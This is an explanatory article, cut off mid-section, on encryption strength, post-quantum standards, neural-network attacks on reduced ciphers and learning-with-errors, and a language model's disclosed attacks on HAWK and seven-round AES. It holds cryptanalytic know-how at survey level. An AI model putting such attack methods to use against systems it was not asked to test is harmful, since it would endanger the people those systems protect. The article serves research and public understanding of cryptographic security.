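# AI-driven cryptanalysis and the encryption that protects AI model weights and data links

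## What is encryption, and how is its strength measured?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat a cryptographic scheme without its secret key. Mathematicians and intelligence agencies did nearly all of this work until 2026, when AI models began to find new attacks. On 3 December 2026, NIST, the US agency whose cryptographic standards much of the world follows, told organisations to speed up their move to newer forms of encryption (NIST, 2026). It was responding to reports from the AI company Anthropic and the National Security Agency (NSA).

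AI companies use encryption to protect their model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Encryption also protects the traffic between users, data centres and AI systems. The danger an attack poses to either depends on which encryption scheme it targets and how much work it takes.

### Ciphers, keys, signatures and hashes

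A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The sender combines the readable message (the plaintext) with the key to produce a ciphertext, and the receiver uses the key to recover the plaintext. The dominant symmetric cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES splits data into 16-byte blocks and scrambles each block in a series of rounds (ten for a 128-bit key), mixing in key material each time. It is fast enough to encrypt everything a computer stores or sends, but both sides must already have the same key, which strangers on the internet do not.

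Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. Each party has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which it keeps secret. In the classic key exchange, Diffie–Hellman, everyone knows a large prime number p and a base g. One side picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other side picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, again mod p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper who sees both messages has no evident way to compute the shared result from them.

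Newer schemes also establish a shared secret, using a key-encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* (Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the internet's technical standards body, divides the process into three operations. The client generates a key pair and sends the server the public key. In the encapsulation step, the server uses that key to produce a fresh shared secret and a ciphertext that hides it, then sends the ciphertext back. The client uses its private key to recover the secret from the ciphertext.

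A hash function has no key. It turns an input of any length into a short digest, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Nobody should be able to find an input that gives a chosen digest, or a collision, meaning two inputs with the same digest.

Digital signatures use hashes. The signer computes a value from the message's digest and a private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. This is how devices check software updates and browsers check websites. In the usual design, two files with the same digest share the same signature, so an attacker who creates a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one can get the harmless file signed and use its signature for the harmful one.

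Public-key operations are slow, so practical systems use them briefly to set up a key, then encrypt the data with a symmetric cipher such as AES. The TLS handshake that opens a secure web connection follows this pattern. As Banerjee and colleagues describe, the new key can encrypt the data directly, or it can encrypt ("wrap") a further key that does. An attacker could therefore expose the data by breaking AES or by breaking the key exchange, which would reveal the AES key. An attacker who can forge a signature may also be able to impersonate one party and set up a key with the other.

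### The hard problems underneath

Each family of public-key schemes relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone has published, very hard to reverse. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly. An attacker who could factor the product could quickly compute the private key. Elliptic-curve schemes rely on discrete logarithms. The key's owner adds together k copies of a point G on a curve and publishes the result, and an attacker has to find k. The original form of Diffie–Hellman relies on the same kind of problem, in which the attacker has to recover a from g^a mod p.

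The main new schemes are based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the task is to find a very short vector in it, given a description made of long, skewed vectors. This is easy to do by eye in two dimensions but hard in hundreds, because the work required by the standard methods grows exponentially with the dimension. Working schemes mostly use a closely related problem called learning with errors, in which the attacker must recover secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to solve the equations. Designers often add algebraic symmetry to get a structured lattice, which makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster but may also give an attacker more to exploit.

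Confidence in AES rests on a design meant to frustrate the attacks its designers knew about, and on its record of surviving everyone else's attacks since it became a standard in 2001. It has no underlying mathematical problem whose difficulty would guarantee its security. To gauge the security margin, cryptanalysts attack round-reduced versions, which repeat the cipher's basic step fewer times, and see how many rounds they can break. They test hash functions the same way. A 2013 collision attack on SHA-256, for example, got through 31 of its 64 rounds.

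Public-key schemes are better founded in one respect, which is that they can have security proofs. Such a proof is usually conditional. It shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the underlying problem. Banerjee and colleagues note a stronger result for lattices, where proofs tie the difficulty of typical instances to that of the hardest ones. But these proofs still rely on a problem that people only believe to be hard. A proof that no fast method of factoring exists would also settle P versus NP, the central question of theoretical computer science. The one-time pad has an unconditional proof, but it requires a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, which makes it impractical for most purposes.

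So we trust nearly all encryption in use because attempts to break it have failed. Those failures are real evidence, but only about the methods people have tried, and that evidence weakens when AI can search for attacks using new methods. NIST drew roughly this conclusion in its December statement, calling it "both prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections now that AI gives them stronger analytic tools.

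### Counting the work

Cryptographers express strength as a security level. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. In the NIST draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) deliberately write only of operations "of some kind", because the security level is a rough measure that largely leaves out the memory and data an attack needs.

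A machine that tests a trillion keys per second would take about 213 days to try all 2^64 keys of a 64-bit cipher, and on average would find the right one in half that time. A million such machines working together would try them all in 18 seconds. To try all 2^128 keys of a 128-bit cipher, the same million machines would need about 11 trillion years, some 780 times the age of the universe.

The length of a key only caps the level. Triple DES, an older cipher, has a 168-bit key, but an attack of about 2^112 operations leaves it with 112 bits of security. For public-key schemes the gap is wider, because there is always a better attack than trying every key. The usual conversions are these:

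| Security level | Symmetric cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | Triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224 bits |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256 bits |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384 bits |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits |

The best general attack on elliptic curves takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so a key provides about half as many bits of security as its length. Factoring methods are more efficient still, so RSA keys have to grow much faster than the security they provide. A hash function's security against collisions, where two inputs produce the same digest, is also half its output length. Among about 2^128 random 256-bit digests, two are likely to match, so SHA-256 offers 128 bits of security against collisions and 256 bits against an attacker trying to match one particular digest.

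All these figures are based on the best published attack. Finding a better one lowers the security level of every key already in use with that algorithm, and it doesn't require access to the machines that hold the keys.

### What counts as a break

Theorists tend to describe an attack by its asymptotic complexity, meaning how the work grows as keys get longer. Users need to know the concrete number of operations at the key size they use, and the two measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack takes 2^(n/4) operations on an n-bit key and another takes 2^60 × n^3. The second is far better asymptotically, since its work grows only as a power of n. At n = 256, though, the first attack takes 2^64 operations and the second takes 2^84, about a million times more. At n = 1,024 the order flips, and the first takes 2^256 while the second takes 2^90. A large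 asymptotic improvement may thus pose no threat to today's keys, but it is still a bad sign, because people tend to find ways to shrink the constant factor, which is 2^60 in this example.

By convention, a scheme counts as broken once an attack beats its advertised security level, even if nobody can carry out the attack. In 2011, cryptographers published a theoretical break of this kind against the full AES-128. It takes about 2^126.1 operations, which is less than four times faster than trying every key, and it needs 2^88 blocks of data under a single key, or roughly 5 × 10^27 bytes.

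The hash function SHA-1 is an example of a practical break. Its 160-bit digest should have given 80 bits of security against collisions. By 2020 researchers could find a collision in about 2^61 operations, and they ran an attack in two months on 900 graphics cards for around $75,000. One proposed dividing line between theoretical and practical attacks is 2^80 operations. Attacks that take between 2^80 and 2^100 operations deserve more concern than those numbers suggest, because later improvements may well make them practical.

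A system can also fail even when its mathematics is sound. A side channel is information that leaks when a scheme runs, such as its timing or power use, and an attacker may be able to work out the key from it. Banerjee and colleagues warn that FN-DSA, a lattice signature scheme, is highly susceptible to side-channel attacks unless certain arithmetic always takes the same time, and whether it does depends heavily on the hardware. Careless operation can do as much damage. Some hash-based signature schemes use up a piece of the private key with each signature. If a signer restores an old backup and uses a piece twice, an attacker may be able to forge signatures.

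A software patch can fix a program that leaks information, but a flaw in the mathematics affects every correct implementation of the scheme. If that flaw is serious, the only fix is to switch to another algorithm. Moody and colleagues write that new standards have historically taken 10 to 20 years to reach full use.

### What a quantum computer would change

The replacement now under way began in response to a different threat, quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently. It works by finding the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7. Their remainders after division by 15 are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is four. Half the period is two, and 7^2 leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side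 of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number of the size used in RSA, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it in a manageable number of steps.

A powerful enough quantum computer would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography all together. According to Banerjee and colleagues, longer keys would not prevent this, except for RSA keys many gigabytes in size. No computer that powerful existed when they wrote in June 2026.

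Symmetric ciphers and hash functions face a much milder danger from Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm. It finds one item among N in about √N steps, so a search through 2^128 AES keys would take 2^64 quantum steps. These steps have to run one after another, which would take about 585 years at a billion steps per second. Adding quantum computers speeds up the search only by the square root of their number, so 256 machines cut the time by a factor of 16, and a thousandfold cut requires a million machines. Christof Zalka has proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better at this kind of blind search.

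Banerjee and colleagues report that experts generally agree that AES-128 remains secure in practice, although the NSA and its French counterpart recommend AES-256. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (2026), the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel likewise weighs doubling key sizes against the huge, serial computation that an attack would need. However, Zalka's proof covers only blind search, so it doesn't rule out that someone could find a pattern inside AES that makes blind search unnecessary, with or without a quantum computer.

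### The post-quantum standards

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) means public-key schemes designed to resist quantum computers. They run on ordinary hardware. Shor's algorithm does not solve the lattice, hash or coding problems behind them, though that alone does not rule out some other algorithm, quantum or classical. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page the agency last updated in June 2026, lists three finished standards and two more selections:

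| Scheme | Purpose | What it rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Key exchange | Structured lattices | Published August 2024 |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Published August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | Signatures | Hash functions | Published August 2024 |
| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Signatures | Structured lattices | In development |
| HQC | Key exchange | Error-correcting codes | Selected March 2025 |

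NIST sorts post-quantum schemes into five security categories, each defined by the difficulty of a familiar attack. Moody and colleagues explain that NIST does not rate the schemes in bits because nobody can predict the cost and speed of future quantum computers well enough. Breaking ML-KEM-512, which is in category 1, should be at least as hard as searching through all AES-128 keys. ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 correspond to AES-192 and AES-256. Because ML-KEM's ratings are based on AES, a serious attack on AES would also make those ratings less reliable.

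Three of the five schemes rest on structured lattices, largely for reasons of size. Lattice public keys are about 6 to 10 times as large as those of RSA or elliptic curves, and lattice signatures are 10 to 100 times as large, but Banerjee and colleagues still consider these the best available for general use. The drawback is that all three schemes rely on the same kind of mathematics. SLH-DSA is a finished alternative for signatures that depends only on hash functions, though it is slower and bulkier than ML-DSA. The alternative for key exchange is HQC, which isn't ready. SecurityWeek reported that NIST planned a draft for early 2026 and a final standard for 2027, but NIST's *Publications* (2017), a list updated in August 2026, shows no HQC draft. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

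The new standards replace RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves for both key exchange and signatures. The final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, whereas the 2024 draft applied this only to the 112-bit security level. An organisation may keep using a deprecated scheme but accepts some risk in doing so. NIST sees no need to replace AES or the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions because of quantum computers.

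## Can a neural network be trained to attack a cipher?

The most direct way to attack a cipher with AI is to train a neural network on the cipher's inputs and outputs. Researchers run the cipher millions of times to produce the training data, then check whether the network has learned a pattern that helps to recover the key. This works on shortened ciphers and on easier versions of the lattice problem behind ML-KEM, but no published attack of this kind defeats a full-strength modern scheme.

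### Gohr's attack on Speck

Aron Gohr (2019), of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, presented the best-known example in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, a talk on his paper at that year's CRYPTO conference. His target was Speck32/64, a small cipher that the NSA published in 2013 for cheap microcontrollers. It encrypts 32 bits at a time with a 64-bit key, in 22 rounds. Each round rotates the left 16 bits, adds the right 16 bits to them, and mixes in a 16-bit round key with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. It then rotates the right half and XORs the new left half into it.

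Gohr built on differential cryptanalysis, a standard technique since about 1990. The attacker picks two plaintexts that differ in a chosen pattern of bits and compares their ciphertexts. The difference between the ciphertexts looks random if the cipher runs enough rounds, but with too few, some differences appear more often than they would by chance.

Gohr used pairs of plaintexts that differed in a single bit, chosen because Speck's first round always changes that difference in the same way. He trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on ten million pairs of ciphertexts to distinguish those from plaintexts with this difference ("real") from those from unrelated plaintexts ("random"), with half the pairs of each kind. The network gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as real.

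*A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) compares Gohr's results with those of a conventional method, which looks up the probability of each ciphertext difference in a full table. Guessing would score 50%.

| Rounds of Speck | Gohr's network | Table of differences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
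| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

Telling real pairs from random ones does not by itself reveal the key, so the attacker collects ciphertexts from a version with one more round than the network can handle, guesses the 16 bits of key material used in the last round, and uses each guess to undo that round. The right guess turns the ciphertexts back into genuine seven-round output, which tends to score high, while a wrong guess scrambles them further and the scores stay low. An accuracy of 61.6% is enough because the attacker can combine the scores of many pairs before ranking the guesses.

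Gohr extended this to 11 rounds by adding three rounds before the network's seven and choosing plaintexts that had a fair chance of producing the right difference after those three. The attack takes about 2^38 operations, 256 times fewer than the 2^46 of the best earlier attack, but needs slightly more data, about 23,000 ciphertext pairs. Later teams extended the approach to 13 rounds. A conventional attack from 2016 reaches 14, but its 2^62.5 operations barely improve on trying all 2^64 keys.

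### What the network had learned

Gohr's network outperformed a full table of differences, so it had to be using something besides the difference. He confirmed this by XORing the same random number into both ciphertexts of a pair, which preserves their difference but changes everything else about them. Without retraining, the network could tell untouched five-round pairs from altered ones 70.7% of the time.

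Benamira and colleagues identified the extra information. They first trained a network on the differences alone, and its accuracy at five rounds fell to 90.6%, about the same as the table's. They then took the pairs that Gohr's network had scored highest and, using the known keys, decrypted them by one round and by two. Two rounds back, 12 of the 32 bits in the difference nearly always had the same value from pair to pair. About 88% of real pairs match this pattern, and Gohr's network classed 99.3% of the matching pairs as real. In effect, it was inferring what the data had looked like two rounds earlier. Speck's layout makes this easier because anyone can compute the right half of the previous round's output without the key.

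To check the explanation, they built a distinguisher without a neural network. It undoes the last round with each of the 4,096 possible values of the relevant key bits, looks up each result in a table made from ten million pairs, and averages the values it finds. Its accuracy was 93.0% at five rounds, 78.8% at six and 60.3% at seven, and at five rounds it agreed with Gohr's network on 97.6% of pairs. They estimated that it also needed slightly less computation than the network.

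The network improved on a known kind of cryptanalysis rather than discovering a new one, which is still impressive because specialists had already studied the cipher closely. The work also challenged the usual way of choosing a difference. A cryptanalyst would normally start from the difference with the most probable path through five rounds, but a network trained on that difference reached only 75.9% accuracy.

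Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, in *Survey: Six Years of Neural Differential Cryptanalysis*, counted 238 works citing Gohr's paper by February 2025 and reviewed the 71 that dealt with neural distinguishers. Most of this research applies his method to other small ciphers or changes the network. For example, *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (2025) describes a key-recovery attack on 17 of the 32 rounds of Simeck32/64. The attack replaces the fixed difference with a relation between one text and a rotated copy of another. Some recent work, such as *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026), aims to make the networks lighter rather than to extend the attacks.

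### Learning with errors

The other main line of research targets learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy equations on which ML-KEM is based. At first glance, LWE looks well suited to machine learning. The secret is a list s of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each sample consists of a random list a of the same length and the number b = a·s + e mod q, where e is a small random error and a·s means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

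Take q = 17 and the secret s = (3, 5):

| Random a | a·s mod 17 | Error e | Published b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| (11, 4) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (6, 2) | 11 | +1 | 12 |

The attacker sees only the first and last columns. Solving the first two rows as if they were exact gives (9, 1), which is off by 6 and 4 because of errors of only one unit. The third row shows the mistake, because (9, 1) would give 5 there instead of 12. With two unknowns, an attacker could test all 289 possible secrets against more samples, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns and q = 3,329.

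Machine learning works well on noisy data, and without the "mod q", ordinary linear regression would average the errors away. The modulus is the main obstacle because a sum wraps round to zero each time it reaches a multiple of q, so two nearly equal sums can produce very different values of b.

### The SALSA attacks

In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict b from a, using samples that all shared one secret, s. If the model does even somewhat better than chance, its weights must contain some information about s. If every entry of s is 0 or 1, the attacker can extract an entry by adding q/2 to the matching entry of a and comparing the model's predictions before and after the change. b should stay the same if the secret entry is 0 and move by q/2 if it is 1.

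The attacker can easily test a candidate secret by computing b − a·s for a set of samples and measuring how widely the results spread. With q = 251, the right secret leaves only the original errors, with a standard deviation of about 3, while a wrong one leaves values with a standard deviation of about 72.

The first results were modest. When the secret's entries could be any number up to q − 1, the models failed with more than two unknowns. With secrets of zeros and ones, the attack reached 128 unknowns, but only three of them could be ones. There are 341,376 such secrets, so a computer could have tried them all in well under the 46 hours the attack took. The attack also used about five million samples, while an attacker targeting the smallest version of ML-KEM would have 768.

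A 2023 successor, PICANTE, dealt with the shortage of samples. It starts from only 4n samples, draws random subsets, and runs each subset through lattice reduction, the standard technique for finding short vectors. This produces millions of new samples with the same secret and smaller entries in a, but larger errors. With smaller entries, sums wrap round less often, so the function is easier for the model to learn. VERDE, also from 2023, improved the reduction step and handled secrets that include −1, and a 2024 version called FRESCA reached 1,024 unknowns.

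The latest advance is *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, April 2026). Its main results for secrets of zeros and ones are below, with the smallest version of ML-KEM for comparison. For a given number of unknowns, a larger q makes the problem easier.

| Attack | Unknowns | Size of q | Nonzero entries in the secret | Samples needed from the target |
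|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | 128 | 8 bits | 3 | about 5 million |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 32 bits | 60 | 1,400 |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 41 bits | 63 | 2,048 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 512 | 41 bits | 75 | 2,048 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 512 | 28 bits | 12 | 2,048 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 256 | 12 bits | 14 | 1,024 |
| *ML-KEM-512* | *512* | *12 bits* | *about 352* | *768 available* |

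In the last two rows, q is the same size, but the best neural attack handles half as many unknowns as ML-KEM-512 has, and only 14 nonzero entries in the secret. ML-KEM-512 draws each entry of its secret from −3 to 3, and about 69% of the entries are nonzero. The chance that a random key has 14 or fewer nonzero entries is below 1 in 2^700.

Lattice reduction shrinks most entries of a but leaves a block of them at full size. Researchers call the secret's entries that correspond to that block "cruel" and the others "cool". For several years, the models recovered only secrets with at most three nonzero cruel entries, however long they were trained. The likely reason is again wrapping, since each additional full-size number in the sum gives it more chances to pass a multiple of q. The original SALSA experiments had already suggested this. With 50 unknowns, the models could recover secrets in which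 8% of the entries were ones, or 30% when the researchers kept the entries of a well below q.

Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit from three to eight, largely by repeating training examples. In one test series, doubling the total amount of training cut the number of guesses needed to find the secret by a factor of about 1.6 when every example was new, and by about 3.9 when each example appeared 50 times. They fitted these rates to a single secret, so the exact values may not hold for others. Making the model bigger didn't help. The preparation took about 42 million processor-hours of lattice reduction, nearly all of it for one setting. *TAPAS* (2025) provides datasets and baseline results for others to try AI attacks on LWE.

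### Comparison with classical attacks

How much the network adds depends on how well other methods solve the same problems. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) compares several attacks on problems with ML-KEM's structure and modulus but very sparse secrets. SALSA recovered a secret with nine nonzero entries, in one of ten attempts at that weight. The run took 36 hours, first on 3,216 processors and then on 256 graphics cards. Cool and Cruel, a method without a neural network, recovered secrets with 11 nonzero entries in 28 hours, with less computation. It guesses the cruel entries by brute force and fills in the cool ones by regression. The primal attack, the usual classical approach, searches for the secret as an unusually short vector in a specially built lattice, and it found nothing in more than 1,100 hours.

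That made the new methods look stronger than decades of lattice cryptanalysis. Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026), in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, overturned that result. They proved that Cool and Cruel is a version of a "dual" attack from 2017. A dual attack uses short vectors from a companion lattice to cancel most of the unknowns, then tests guesses for the rest. SALSA trains on the same reduced data, and in their reading the model appears to carry out the same attack implicitly.

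Karenin and colleagues also tuned the primal attack properly. On the instance with 11 nonzero entries, it succeeded in five of six attempts, in at most six hours, on one server with a single graphics card. Cool and Cruel had succeeded in two of ten attempts, using 161 processor cores and 256 older graphics cards. The tuned attack also solved an instance with 12 nonzero entries in about 36 hours.

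Alfarano and colleagues report that their 2026 attack beats non-neural methods at comparable budgets, but the non-neural method in their comparison is Cool and Cruel. Until someone compares the neural attack with the tuned primal attack on the same instances, there is little reason to think the neural approach leads even on sparse secrets.

Designers use sparse secrets in homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, because they make the calculations faster. Some have proposed secrets with as few as 22 or 24 nonzero entries, in much larger dimensions. This research is a useful warning to those designers, but Karenin and colleagues note that the sparse secrets in these benchmarks do not threaten existing LWE schemes.

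### Why a good cipher leaves so little to learn

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time in whichever direction reduces its errors. This method depends on a network doing slightly better when it gets slightly closer to the right answer. Cipher designers try to remove this gradual improvement. Changing one bit of the key should change each bit of the ciphertext with probability one half, so a key with 127 of its 128 bits right gives output as wrong as a random key's.

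On Speck, the network's advantage over guessing shrinks quickly as rounds are added, from 42.9 percentage points at five rounds to 28.8 at six, 11.6 at seven and 1.4 at eight. As a rule of thumb, exploiting an advantage of ε takes about 1/ε² pairs, which is roughly 75 pairs at seven rounds and 5,000 at eight. The eighth round cut the advantage about eightfold. If each later round did the same, the advantage at the full 22 rounds would be around 2^−48, and an attacker would need about 2^96 pairs. A 32-bit block allows only 2^31 pairs with a given difference. This is a crude extrapolation, but it would have to overestimate the pairs needed by a factor of about 2^65 for the attacker to have enough.

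Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, proved that any single differential path through four of AES-128's ten rounds has a probability of at most 2^−150. That is too low to exploit, because a 128-bit block has only 2^128 possible plaintexts. The proof covers only this type of pattern, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of attack.

A simpler puzzle shows the same difficulty. Suppose the answer is the XOR of some hidden subset of the input bits. A guess that includes all but one of the right bits matches the true answer exactly half the time, the same as a completely wrong guess, so the errors don't help identify the missing bit. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes theoretical work on functions built from XORs like these. In theory, a learning algorithm can find some patterns of this type in less than exponential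 time, but in experiments the computation needed grew exponentially with the input size and the number of bits in each XOR. LWE uses addition mod q instead of XOR, and the problem gets harder for the SALSA models in much the same way as the number of nonzero entries grows.

None of this proves that gradient descent is weaker than other methods in principle. *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?*, by Shafran, Malach and colleagues, studies how gradient-based methods can simulate other cryptographic attackers. But somebody has to know an attack before it can be simulated. People also supplied much of what made these attacks work in practice. Gohr chose a difference that suited Speck, and most of the computing for SALSA's successors was lattice reduction done before training began.

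These networks do much better on physical leaks such as power traces, where the signal is far stronger. The new attacks of 2026 came from language models that reason about a scheme's design, and that approach can succeed even when the ciphertext shows no pattern for a network to learn.

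## How did a language model find new attacks on HAWK and AES?

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it had not yet released to the public. One badly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was a candidate to become a US standard. The other speeds up the best attack on a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affects any system in use, since nobody has deployed HAWK and the AES attack does not work on the full ten rounds.

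### The problem behind HAWK

Ten cryptographers designed HAWK to sign quickly and keep its keys and signatures small. In May 2026 it was one of nine candidates to reach the third round of NIST's search for additional signature schemes, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it was the only one based on lattices. Its security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem rather than learning with errors.

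Two lattices are isomorphic if one is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, and hides it behind an awkward description. The private key is a set of vectors that generates the grid, and the public key gives only their lengths and the angles between them.

A two-dimensional private key might consist of the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key would then give their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3, which encodes the angle between them. The attacker doesn't know the coordinates, but can look for perpendicular combinations of length 1, because those must be the axes of the grid. The first vector minus the second has squared length 5 − 2×3 + 2 = 1. The first minus twice the second has squared length 5 − 4×3 + 4×2 = 1, and the two results are perpendicular. The attacker can use these axes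 to construct a private key that signs as well as the original. Trial and error is enough in two dimensions, but the grid in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

An automorphism is a symmetry of a lattice, meaning a rotation or reflection that moves every lattice point onto a lattice point. For example, a square grid has a reflection across its horizontal axis. This reflection leaves only the points on that axis in place, so an attacker who knows it can search that line for an axis vector instead of the whole grid. The same method halves the number of dimensions to search in HAWK's lattice.

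The grid is known to have such symmetries, but it is hard to express one in terms of the public key, whose vectors point in directions the attacker doesn't know. HAWK's algebraic structure reveals a few "trivial" automorphisms, but these don't help. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in their paper *HAWK* that one nontrivial automorphism would halve HAWK's bits of security, but they did not have one, so HAWK seemed safe.

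Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, wrote in slides for a talk on the work that HAWK had already "dodged two bullets", meaning attacks on closely related problems that fail against HAWK's particular structure. In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), the cryptographer John Preuß Mattsson quotes NIST as saying that a primary challenge for HAWK would be a fuller understanding of its relatively new security assumption.

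### The missing symmetry

Mythos found a way to compute a nontrivial automorphism from the public key. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes the method. The entries of HAWK's vectors are polynomials, and the automorphism flips the sign of the coefficient of every odd power. If B is the private key and τ(B) is the private key after these sign flips, the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B) describes the automorphism in the public key's coordinates. Computing V this way requires the private key, which the attacker is trying to find.

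However, V also satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients anyone can compute from the public key. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as HAWK's grid, and V is one of its shortest vectors. The attack then has three steps:

1. Compute the new lattice from the public key, which is quick.
2. Find its shortest vectors by lattice reduction. This is the expensive step. HAWK-512 has 514 of them, and a simple test of odd and even coefficients picks out V and −V.
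3. Use V to find the half of the original grid that the symmetry leaves in place, and recover a working private key from it by van Gent and Pulles's method.

The second step adapts a 2023 algorithm by Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers. Earlier attacks on this family of problems used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which gives a larger lattice under the same construction.

### What the attack costs

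The amount of computation lattice reduction takes depends on the dimension in which the attacker has to find shortest vectors. The best earlier attack on HAWK-512 needed dimension 452, and the new one needs 257. Anthropic describes this as halving the "effective key size", because the keys now give roughly the protection that keys half as long were supposed to give.

| Version | Dimension before | Dimension after | Cost before | Proven cost after | Estimated cost after |
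|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | – | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^147 |

HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers published as a target. By Anthropic's figures, the attack cuts the work of breaking it by a factor of about 67 million (2^26). Straznickas and Weis put the work before the attack at 2^62, which makes the factor about 17 million. The attack is practical, and it recovered the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys in a few hours each on one 96-core server.

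The costs for the two larger versions count logic gates, so they aren't comparable with the first row. The proven figures are upper limits. The estimates in the last column use the same kind of heuristic that HAWK's designers used, and they nearly halve the exponent. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are still far too hard to break in practice, but neither meets its target any longer. HAWK-512 was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST estimates would take about 2^143 gates. According to the estimates in the table, only HAWK-1024 now reaches that level.

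Doubling the key size would therefore repair HAWK, but HAWK would lose its main advantage, the small combined size of its public key and signature. These total 1,579 bytes for HAWK-512 and 3,661 bytes for HAWK-1024, which is about the same as the 3,732 bytes of the smallest version of the existing standard, ML-DSA.

Anthropic had shown the attack to the HAWK team in June. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the public announcement on NIST's mailing list, and the team withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The attack doesn't apply to the lattice scheme FN-DSA, whose public key does not reveal the lengths and angles of the private vectors.

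Another paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), describes an algorithm that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, so longer keys would give little protection. The algorithm depends on four unproven assumptions from number theory. The attack that Mythos found is weaker but needs no such assumptions, and anyone can run its code.

### Seven rounds of AES

The second result improves a line of attacks that began in 2008. Each round of AES replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and XORs in key material. A meet-in-the-middle attack precomputes part of the cipher, stores the results in a table, and works inward through the remaining rounds until it reaches values it can look up in the table.

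To attack seven rounds of AES, the attacker treats the cipher as a four-round core with one round before it and two after. The core receives 256 inputs that are identical except in one byte, which takes every possible value. Recording the same byte of each output gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists, but Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes of internal data determine the whole list.

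The attacker computes the possible lists and stores them in a table. The attacker then obtains real ciphertexts, guesses the key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds, works out the list the core must have produced, and looks it up. A wrong guess almost never gives a list in the table.

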